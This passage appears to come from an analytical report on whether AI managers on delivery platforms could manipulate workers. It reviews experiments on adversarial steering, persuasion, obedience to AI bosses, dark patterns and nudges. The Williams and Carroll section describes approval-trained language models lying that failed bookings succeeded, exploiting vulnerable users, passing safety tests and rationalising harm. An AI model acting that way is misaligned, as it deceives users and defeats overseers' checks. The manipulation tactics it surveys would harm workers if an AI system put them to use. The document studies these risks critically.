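The adversary trained to steer people had learned something specific to them. It got a textbook learning algorithm called Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time, while a second adversary, trained against Q-learning, managed 73%. The second adversary managed only 58% against the stand-in for people.

For labour platforms, the limit of 25 rewards may be the most instructive detail. Suppose a regulator requires a platform to offer each courier as many well-paid orders by day as by night. The platform could comply and still teach a courier that only nights are worth working, by making the well-paid daytime offers at hours when she rarely looks at the app. An audit that only counted offers would not detect this. However, the 70% figure measures people's choices rather than how much money they lost, which could not have been much with 50 rewards of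 a cent each.

The second task tested whether people could hold back a response. They saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind and do nothing for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes, and its goal was to cause mistakes. It had no information about the individual participant and relied on what it had learned from the stand-in, which Dezfouli and colleagues had fitted to data from 770 people who saw the rare shapes at random points.

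The 139 people who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the 9.5 made under a random order. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 errors or more. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people slipped more often, but didn't bunch them so tightly that people would become more alert. A platform has little use for such slips, but it might well benefit from knowing when tired people say yes, and the result suggests that it could learn when to make requests without a profile of any individual.

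The third task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and decided how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of it. They based the stand-in on 232 people who had played against a partner that repaid at random.

One adversary's goal was to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments at first, which led people to invest more, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than the random partner had.

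Another adversary's goal was to make both sides' total earnings equal. For example, if a person invested 10 of her 20 units, it returned about 10 of the resulting 30, so each side ended the round with about 20. It too made high repayments in the early rounds to win people's trust, but it used that trust to split the earnings evenly. With 155 people, it left a smaller gap in earnings than either the random partner or the greedy adversary.

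The two adversaries learned from the same records by the same method, so the greedy one's goal explains why the people who faced it fared worse. This experiment with real people found what Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of video recommendations would lead one to expect.

### Messages to unpaid volunteers

None of these tasks involved persuasion in words, but *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (Segal, Gal and colleagues, 2018) studied written messages to volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a website where people classify pictures of galaxies for astronomers. Most volunteers leave after a few pictures. The software could choose among three messages. One told the volunteer how helpful she had been and asked her not to stop yet, one mentioned the thousands of other people taking part, and one told her not to worry about being right. People had written all three, so the software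 only had to learn when to send a message and which one to send.

Segal and colleagues first sent messages at random times and recorded what volunteers did next, collecting about 480,000 records. The leaders of the Galaxy Zoo community allowed only one message per session. The software had little data about a volunteer early in a session, but if it waited to send the message, she might leave first.

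The software tracked how many galaxies the volunteer had classified that session, how long she had been active, how long she spent on each picture, and how likely she was to leave within five minutes. For each combination of these, it used the earlier records to estimate how many classifications would follow each message, and compared these estimates with the value of waiting. The calculation took three and a half hours on a MacBook Air, so a company wouldn't need much computing power to do the same.

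In May and June 2017, Segal and colleagues randomly divided more than 3,300 volunteers into four groups. One group got messages under the learned policy. Another got the message about being helpful whenever a volunteer seemed about to leave, the best method known at the time. A third got messages at random moments, and the last got none. Volunteers under the learned policy made 69% more classifications than those under the older method.

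The 69% comes from a comparison that includes only volunteers who received a message, and under the learned policy only those who received at least one message about the community or about mistakes. The software sent those messages to volunteers in particular situations, who might have classified more galaxies anyway, so the 69% is not a reliable estimate of what a website would gain by switching policies.

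Sending messages at random times made no significant difference compared with sending none, so the wording alone seems to have had little effect. Much of what the software learned seems to have been when to send messages, which an AI manager restricted to approved messages could also learn.

Segal and colleagues also found, in simulations, that past records could give them badly wrong estimates of how well a policy would do. They therefore added a final check on a separate set of records, which replaced the message chosen for a situation if another had done better. In a second live test, with about 1,800 volunteers, they compared the policy with and without this check. Among people with a single session who received a message, the corrected policy led to significantly more classifications. Without such a check, a company with plenty of data could still end up with the wrong messages.

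Segal and colleagues counted classifications but didn't measure whether volunteers were glad they had stayed. The software earned one point for every classification, accurate or not, so it could send a careless volunteer a message saying she had been "extremely helpful". Its score also covered only the current session, so it didn't reflect whether she came back.

This doesn't make the messages manipulative. A volunteer who spends her evening classifying galaxies may well like to hear that her work helps. But Segal and colleagues end their paper by warning about the use of such methods for financial or political gain.

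### Language models trained on approval

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing among three. For the simulations mentioned in the previous section, Williams and Carroll started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of further training, it talked to users played by another language model, which rated its answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The training then made answers like those that got a thumbs-up more likely and answers like those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

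Nobody asked the model to manipulate users, and at the start it rarely gave bad advice. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error, and they gave low ratings when told about it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

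The experiment on targeting used conversations about problems such as gambling and smoking. The model received a short background note on each user. A few notes suggested that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these users gave high ratings when the model encouraged the habit. The other users gave higher ratings to sound advice. The model learned to give each group what it rated highly, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

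Williams and Carroll then ran the trained models through public tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The scores often didn't change, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. These tests contain few of the cues that set off the behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats everyone else. Having another language model judge the training conversations worked better, at least when the harm was blatant, but only the company that trains the model can do that. An outside inspector who tests a platform's AI manager with invented couriers could miss the behaviour too, because those couriers may not give the cues that set it off.

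Reading the model's reasoning may not help much to detect manipulation either. When Williams and Carroll let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. They note that this text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A company that checks an AI manager's reasoning for manipulation might therefore find stated concern for the courier instead.

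Williams and Carroll tried to fix the problem, with mixed results. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second model veto harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

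The same thing happened with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are much less capable than the ones companies now use as agents. Williams and Carroll expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Newer models might also resist such training better, and experiments on models from 2024 can't show which effect is stronger.

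### The dispute over what the models discovered

Micah Carroll replied online to a critic of the paper, whose main complaint was that the background notes told the model who was vulnerable, so it hadn't discovered this itself. In the critic's view, the paper shows only that a model will learn to manipulate people if someone tells it which of them are easy to manipulate.

Carroll conceded that the explicit notes were a poor choice that "got locked in early on". He agreed that further experiments should test whether a model can work out, over several turns of conversation, who is vulnerable, and he expected that it could. In the simplest case, the model would ask a question whose answer separates the two kinds of user, then use the answer to decide how to treat the user.

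But he also argued that telling a model that someone is gullible isn't the same as telling it to exploit that person. Because of its safety training, the model is at first more careful with such a user. In preliminary follow-up experiments without the explicit description, models still identified the gullible users and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. Williams and Carroll state in the paper that their results hold without the description.

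Carroll's argument is the more convincing one in this exchange. The description was a flaw in the design but probably didn't cause the result. The point also matters less for workers than for chatbot users, because a platform has months of records showing who gives in to a certain kind of message and doesn't have to guess from a conversation. Some weaknesses can also be exploited without targeting. Nobody in the booking setting could see that the booking had failed, and no courier can see how many others received the same "urgent" request.

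The simulated users are a more serious limitation. Carroll thought it unfair to call the work a toy demonstration, as the critic wanted to, because the conversations are much more realistic than the grid worlds and diagrams of earlier research, and the argument requires only that a small minority of real people give feedback in this way. The work therefore shows that the danger is possible, but not how many such people there are or whether a model could find them among the noisy ratings of real users. The paper cites a study with human evaluators as support, but Carroll later tried to build on that study and then asked, in the title of a post, whether its evidence is valid.

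The critic also mentioned an experiment in which models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of 36,000 cases, even after training designed to encourage it, which might suggest that manipulation would be rare too. Carroll guessed that manipulation is much easier to discover by chance, because small changes in an answer bring small improvements in the rating. An AI manager would probably learn it in the same gradual way, since a slightly more effective message brings in slightly more couriers.

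The critic suggested that the user shouldn't be the main source of feedback. This is sensible advice for a chatbot, since somebody else can rate its answers, but it doesn't help much with an AI manager, whose score depends on what the courier does. Even if the company never asks for her opinion, the system still has to get her to accept the order.

### From a short task to a job

The people who faced Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries received 40 cents, plus small winnings in two of the tasks, and the Galaxy Zoo volunteers received nothing. Real wages could make people harder or easier to steer. A courier has good reason to watch her hourly earnings, and might notice a loss that a volunteer would never think about. But she may also feel that she has to keep working to pay her rent, whereas a volunteer who is tired of galaxies can close the page. A platform can also vary her pay, which is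 a much stronger tool than a friendly message.

Jobs also last longer than experiments. In the trust game, the number of rounds was known in advance, so the greedy adversary lost nothing by keeping all of the final investment. A platform can rarely predict which delivery will be a courier's last, so it has more reason to keep her trust, at least if she would be hard to replace.

A long relationship leaves time for slower kinds of influence, such as building habits. Williams and Carroll tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was so unstable that the models became no more harmful than with one or two. They blame the training method. Their experiments don't yet support the theoretical claim that longer horizons make more manipulation worthwhile, though it may well be right.

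Workers can also talk to each other, whereas participants in the trust game played alone. If investors could share their experiences, they would soon learn to keep their money in round ten. Couriers in a group chat would find it harder to detect something like the hidden rewards in the choice task, because those rewards depended on each person's own choices and involved no false statement.

The company can also learn from couriers' resistance. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that if people don't respond as planned, an experimenter can add the new responses to the data, refit the model that stands in for people, and train the system against it again. They conjecture that this will often work eventually. With couriers, the result would depend on whether they learn to resist through their group chat faster than the company retrains the system. A platform could test this by sending some couriers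 messages chosen by a learned policy and others random messages for six months, and asking both groups, the morning after a shift, whether they were glad they had kept working.

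## Experiments on whether people do what an AI asks

A program that can steer people in a simple game may still fail to get a courier to ride for another hour. She has to read its request and agree to it, and she may know that no person wrote it. In some experiments, researchers had language models argue with people and measured how far the people's views moved. The models were usually more persuasive than human beings. In others, researchers put an AI or a robot in charge and measured whether people followed its instructions. In most of these experiments, people obeyed it less than they obeyed a human.

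### Language models against skilled persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. They ran four experiments, with 6,923 people recruited online and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

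The 56 debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them good reason to try hard. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
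|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | A prompt to persuade by giving information | about 13 |

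The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. After adjustment for luck, no individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

These are large differences by the standards of political persuasion, but agreeing with a policy doesn't require a person to do anything. Hackenburg and colleagues mention their earlier work, in which an AI's effect on people's attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on their actions. Conversations packed with information were the most effective at changing minds but less effective at getting people to take political action. So a system could convince a courier that Friday nights are busy without getting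 her to work them.

### A pound for charity

The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving participants a chance to donate. Participants first talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

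People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as professionals raising money for a cause they knew well. But participants earned about £12 an hour, so the extra 21p that the average person gave after a ten-minute conversation with the AI was only roughly one minute's pay.

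Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers seems to have come from larger gifts. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points, and the average gift among those who gave by about 13p. An AI manager might likewise find it easier to persuade a courier who is already working to stay out longer than to persuade one who has decided to stay at home to come in, though an experiment on donations is weak evidence for this.

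The canvassers had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't begin a reply until the other person had finished. They might do better face to face. The request was also easy to grant, because participants were asked to give money they had only just received to a well-known children's charity. By contrast, a courier who accepts another delivery gives up half an hour of her evening to earn a few dollars and benefit a company.

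About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. In the experiments on policy, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This decay is less reassuring about work than about politics, because a platform needs a courier's agreement only for one night and can ask again the next day. The donation experiment doesn't show whether the AI would remain as persuasive over repeated conversations, because each participant had only one.

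### Many claims, true or not

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by holding an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the test can't separate their effects. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims persuaded more.

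Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

An AI manager would lose much of the advantage that let AI beat the debaters, because its messages would have to be short. A message on a courier's phone has room for perhaps fifteen words, and she may read it at a traffic light. She won't read 300 words about tonight's demand. But an AI that writes short messages still did about as well as world-class debaters, and a company can run it for every courier at once.

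The risk of manipulation seems greater where workers have longer exchanges with the system, for example when a courier writes to ask why her pay has dropped. The AI could reply with a dozen claims about demand, weather and other couriers' earnings, few of which she could check. If the system's reward depends only on whether she keeps working, it has no incentive to choose true claims over false ones.

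Tailoring the message to the person may matter less than one would expect, at least in politics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting. Experiments from 2024 found that messages written to fit a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. But large experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 found that personalisation had only small effects and that richness in facts mattered most. Neither result settles the question for a labour platform, which can use its records of each courier's past responses instead of a personality profile.

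### Assistants with a hidden aim

In the debates, the AI argued openly for one side. An AI manager might instead present itself as a helper while pursuing the company's goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested something similar with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025). Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either financial, such as choosing a product, or emotional, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The participant rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant, and rated them again.

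There were three assistants. The neutral one tried to benefit the user. The two manipulative ones each had a hidden aim of moving the user towards a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

In the financial situations, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the plain manipulative assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a somewhat smaller gap.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. The assistant with the list of tactics was no more effective than the plain one, with people switching in 59.6% of the financial cases and 41.5% of the emotional ones.

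The neutral assistant often led people to the best option, so part of this gap comes from losing that help rather than from pressure to choose badly. Sabour and colleagues had no comparison group that decided without an assistant. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might look harder at the price when spending their own money.

The most useful finding for this subject is that the tactics added nothing. One explanation is that a language model has already learned such tactics in training, so a list of them adds little. Another is that obvious tactics put people on their guard. In the financial situations, 29% of those who dealt with the tactical assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative one. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit from the tactics, because it had only about 39 people for each assistant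 in each kind of situation. People's ratings of the options moved somewhat further under the tactical assistant in the financial situations, but less far in the emotional ones.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal of moving the person towards one option. In one version, they also instructed it to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. In the other, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

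In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it wasn't. But the instructions made little difference to what people thought or did. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, by about the same amount. On investments, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views people already held, but no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it did reverse more people's preferences than the other version.

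People changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an out-group or hinted that they couldn't trust their surroundings. The model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so this correlation doesn't establish that guilt backfires.

Both experiments fit the theory that an AI's objective matters more than its technique. A company that forbids its AI manager to use guilt trips and false urgency, but still rewards it for every accepted order, may remove the worst messages and keep most of the influence. An inspector who counts manipulative phrases would have the same problem, because the count is a poor measure of how much the AI influenced people.

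The results on real commitments were less consistent than those on beliefs. Compared with the cards, the model made people more willing to stake a bonus of about a dollar on their chosen investment, but no more willing to donate to a campaign about a policy or to give up their bonus for a trial of a supplement. In the policy conversations, the model had argued for the policy and not for the donation, so the donation result is a weaker test than the Save the Children experiment. Results in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Delivery platforms operate in all three countries, but a test on American volunteers would be a poor guide to how couriers in Delhi would respond.

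### Orders from a machine

All these systems had to persuade people, whereas a boss can often just tell them what to do. Four online experiments with 1,701 people tested whether an AI boss can do the same, using an instruction that most people would consider wrong.

In the first, participants played a personnel officer at a firm that had to cut salaries. They read about Jamie Williams, a personal assistant with a two-year-old child and no partner, and proposed a pay cut between $0 and $5,000. Their supervisor then told them that single parents take more days off, so the cut should be $4,151. For half the participants the supervisor was a human called Alex Davie, and for the other half a computer program called CompNet. Both gave the same instruction in the same words. Participants then made a final decision, and the researchers calculated how far each had moved towards the instruction:

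adherence = (final cut − first cut) / (instructed cut − first cut)

A participant who ignored the supervisor scored 0, and one who obeyed fully scored 1. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor, Alex Davie, and 0.24 for the AI, CompNet. At those averages, someone who first proposed $1,000 would have ended at about $1,977 under Davie and $1,756 under CompNet.

Making the AI seem more human didn't raise its score. In the second experiment, a program with a natural voice that supposedly felt emotions scored 0.27, the same as one with a robotic voice and no emotions, while the human scored 0.37. Making the human supervisor seem less humane did lower the score. In the third experiment, a supervisor described as having little empathy and poor foresight scored 0.26, about the same as the AI's 0.27, while one described as compassionate and thoughtful scored 0.42. People seem more willing to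 do something harsh for a boss who they believe has understood what it means, and they seem not to believe this of an AI or a callous human.

In the last experiment, participants believed they were recommending a real bonus of up to a dollar for another participant, described as an unemployed single parent. A human or AI supervisor told them to recommend 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI, so the gap remained when participants thought someone else's earnings were at stake.

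In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the gap between obedience to the human and obedience to the AI was especially wide among people who said that they generally obey superiors without question. If this holds up, an AI manager is badly placed to exploit deference to authority, because the most deferential workers obey people much more readily than AI.

Participants moved about a quarter of the way towards a discriminatory order from a computer program, so these results do not show that people disobey machines. Some of that shift may not have been obedience. In the bonus experiment, participants could earn extra if their recommendation matched the other person's actual performance, so the supervisor's message was also a tip about how to earn the bonus. The formula used to measure the shift comes from research on how people take advice.

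Experiments with robots give more mixed results. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found that people obeyed a robot experimenter less than a human one. *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick* (Hopkin) reports that robots persuade better when they appear as a peer than as an authority figure. But *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?* (Hou, Lee and Jung, 2023) reports that robots in power can have more influence on people's decisions than humans.

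Legitimacy might explain some of the disagreement. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, argue that people follow a robot put in charge of them only if they accept its authority. A delivery platform that calls its couriers independent gives them little reason to accept its software's authority, so a friendly suggestion might work better than an order.

Karli et al. (2023) had people cook with a robot that made mistakes, and found that minimal changes in what it said altered how much authority people saw in it. Software that tests different wordings might learn to sound like a supervisor to one courier and a colleague to another.

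Software can also change how people work without arguing or giving orders. In an online experiment with a real task, people who knew that an AI would judge their work produced more than people who expected a human judge, but the quality was lower, presumably because they had guessed what an AI would reward. A platform that wants completed deliveries may accept lower quality in return for higher output, even if its customers would object.

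### When workers push back

Outside the laboratory, people can get an AI system changed as well as refuse what it asks. *The rise of the bot boss* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes Jason Thatcher and colleagues' study of ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from Wikipedia in 2010. It caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it also removed good edits. The study analysed several weeks of public debate during the bot's approval. Contributors objected, and the developers refined its rules, limited its power and created a formal way to challenge its decisions.

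This was an analysis of one debate, not an experiment, so it can't show that people resist bots more than they resist human editors. It does show why the resistance worked. Contributors couldn't argue with the bot, but they could go to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could go to the developers. A courier whose complaint goes to a chatbot has no such committee. The contributors also debated in public and didn't depend on Wikipedia for their income.

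Refusal also matters above the level of the workers, because a company that wants to mislead its couriers has usually needed somebody to write the message or give the order, and that person might object. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and machines object when asked to cheat.

The experiments used a simple game in which a person privately sees the result of a die roll and reports it, earning one cent for a reported 1 and up to six cents for a 6. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for either a language model or one of 975 human participants to report the rolls for them. The human reporters earned money for following the instructions they received.

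Both humans and machines almost always complied with instructions to be honest. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. The human reporters were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although refusing cost them money. The difference remained when people and machines received each other's instructions, so it didn't depend on how the requests were worded.

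Warning the models reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A company using an AI manager would therefore have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and forbid it by name. These models are now old, and newer ones might refuse more often. But the warnings worked best on GPT-4, the oldest of them, so there is no obvious trend towards more refusals.

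Köbis and colleagues also studied the people giving the instructions. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they instead set a dial for a machine, anywhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full honesty. The dial let them profit from cheating without telling anyone to cheat. Similarly, a manager who tells an AI to maximise completed deliveries never has to ask for a misleading message, and he can say he didn't order it if the AI sends one.

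In this game, people gave instructions to machines rather than the reverse, so the results don't measure whether a courier would obey an AI. They concern the earlier step, in which a company tells a dispatcher to send her the false message about double pay. If the company replaces a human dispatcher with a language model, it may lose the employee who would have said that the message was a lie.

### Why arguments work better than orders

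The persuasion and obedience experiments seem to contradict each other because they compare different things. Hackenburg and colleagues let the AI write at any length and concealed that it was an AI. The experiments with Alex Davie and CompNet gave both supervisors the same words and revealed which one was the AI. The AI was more persuasive than humans when it could write more than they did, but it was obeyed less when only its identity differed. This fits the finding that restricting the AI to human length and speed removed its advantage in persuasion.

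Neither set of experiments covers an AI manager, which could write as much as it liked to workers who would often know it was an AI. Its skill would make workers more likely to do what it asked, but knowing it was an AI might make them less likely to, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The evidence that disclosure is the whole explanation is weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a finding that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues told participants in the investment and supplement tasks that they were testing an AI platform, and on investments the model still influenced them more than the cards did. People may judge an argument by its content but an order by the standing of whoever gives it. If so, requiring AI managers to identify themselves would weaken their commands but leave their arguments about as persuasive. It would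 also let workers know whom to complain about, which matters where an AI agent hires people without telling them what it is.

The stakes don't explain the difference either, at least within the range tested. AI did better than humans both when people expressed an opinion and when they gave away part of a pound, and worse both when the pay cut was imaginary and when the bonus seemed real. But all these sums are tiny. Someone who gives 21p to a charity after a pleasant chat might be much more careful if the request meant giving up an evening with her children.

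Pay could affect compliance more. Participants in the persuasion experiments earned the same whether or not they changed their minds, and CompNet controlled promotions only in a fictional scenario. A real platform's software assigns orders, so a courier may follow its suggestion only because she expects to lose work otherwise, even if she isn't persuaded by it and doesn't respect its authority. Some human reporters in the die-roll game turned down money to avoid doing wrong, but the sums were a few cents, and they weren't going to need another job from the same employer.

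Paid volunteers may also be unusually cooperative, because they have signed up to follow a researcher's instructions and some will guess what the researcher hopes to find. This probably exaggerates how much people are swayed, but it matters less for comparisons between AI and humans, because the same kind of people responded to both. Politeness alone is unlikely to explain the results of the policy experiments, since a trace of the AI's effect remained months later.

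Much of the resistance probably came from what participants were asked to do. The supervisors wanted them to punish a single parent, and many participants in the die-roll game refused dishonest instructions even though these came from people. Much of the apparent reluctance to obey may be reluctance to wrong someone else. Most requests to a courier don't involve wronging anyone else. A courier who would refuse to cut a colleague's pay may still accept an eleventh delivery when she is too tired to ride safely, because the risk seems to be hers alone.

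## Experiments on dark patterns and nudges

Even when a platform can't persuade a courier or give her orders, it can design the screen on which she makes her decision. Most experiments on dark patterns involve consumers, because shops and subscription services have long used such designs on their customers, but each main kind of dark pattern has a workplace equivalent.

| Kind | On a shopping site | In a courier's app |
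|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Joining takes one click, and cancelling takes a phone call | Accepting an order takes one tap, and declining it takes three screens and a reason |
| Urgency | A clock counts down to the end of a sale that never ends | An offer vanishes after eight seconds |
| Shaming | The button for refusing reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" | The log-off button reads "Leave customers waiting" |
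| Hidden information | Fees appear on the last page | The full pay or the destination appears only after she accepts |
| Forced continuity | A free trial becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels | The app queues the next order before she has finished this one, unless she opts out |

Most of these designs resemble legitimate ones. A delivery offer can't stay open for ten minutes because the food would go cold, and a courier who gets her next order early spends less time waiting unpaid. A countdown becomes a dark pattern when the company sets it to eight seconds so that she has no time to work out whether the job is worth taking. Uber has used some of these designs on its drivers.

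Dark patterns are very common in consumer software. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 240 popular mobile apps that found dark patterns in 95% of them, with an average of more than seven per app.

### Making it hard to refuse

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran the best-known experiments on how well dark patterns work, reported in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told a representative sample of Americans that they now had a data-protection plan, free at first and then charged monthly, and varied how hard it was to decline.

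One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, with an accept button marked as recommended and a button for "other options". Anyone who chose the other options then had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw an aggressive version, where people who still refused had to sit through timed screens about identity theft and then answer a confusing question about whether they were sure.

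About 11% of the first group kept the plan, compared with 26% under the mild design and 42% under the aggressive one. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance with no visible loss of goodwill, so a company that worries about its reputation has good reason to prefer mild dark patterns. People with less education were also significantly more susceptible to the mild design. If the same is true of workers, mild dark patterns will do the most harm to those with the fewest other jobs to choose from.

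In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested different dark patterns separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded wording and claims that many others had signed up worked moderately well, while telling people they must act now had no effect. When dark patterns were used, the price of the plan hardly affected whether people took it.

These results suggest that hiding the log-off button would keep more couriers working than the message about $150 would, because a hidden button makes it harder to leave, while the message only changes how couriers feel about leaving. The failure of "act now" may not carry over to the workplace, however. Shoppers can ignore a false deadline, but a courier's deadline is real, since an order not accepted within eight seconds goes to someone else.

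Some of the 42% may have kept the data-protection plan only to escape the screens, since they could then get on with the survey and perhaps cancel later. A courier would have less reason to give in this way, because she has to deliver any order she accepts. Unless the company keeps moving the log-off button, she will also soon learn where it is from using the app every night, so obstruction should work less well on her over time.

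Distraction could make workers more susceptible to dark patterns. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up project by Strahilevitz and three colleagues on whether dark patterns are more effective when people are multitasking. Couriers often are, since many offers reach them in traffic.

Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers *knowingly* confuse or manipulate users. That definition covers a product team that deliberately hides a button from couriers, but not a program that arrives at the same layout by trial and error, even though the button is equally hard for couriers to find in both cases.

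### The dispute over nudges

Nudges hardly change how difficult it is to refuse, so they should have smaller effects than dark patterns. Researchers disagree about how much smaller.

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined the results of more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who gets the nudge shows more of the intended behavior than about 67% of those who don't, which would make nudging very effective for its low cost.

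Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied with a reanalysis titled *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Publication bias arises because journals prefer striking results. If twenty small teams test a useless nudge, the one that finds an effect by chance publishes and the others don't, so the published average is too high. After a statistical correction for the missing studies, Maier and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a range of uncertainty that reached down to zero. Any such correction is limited by its reliance on a model of unseen studies.

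For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The records covered 126 trials, including those that failed, and 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

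The size of the effect can determine whether a platform would rather nudge its workers or pay them. In the earlier worked example, 30% of couriers accept an offer at $5, and the firm's alternative to sending a message is to raise the pay to $7. The table shows what the firm would earn if its message were exactly as effective as the average nudge, according to each estimate. (The first two rows use a standard conversion from standard deviations to percentages.)

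| What the firm does | Couriers who accept | Expected margin per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Message, effect as in Mertens and colleagues | 48.3% | $2.42 |
| Message, effect as in Maier and colleagues | 31.5% | $1.58 |
| Message, effect as in academic trials | 38.7% | $1.94 |
| Message, effect as in government trials | 31.4% | $1.57 |
| Pay rise to $7 | 60% | $1.80 |

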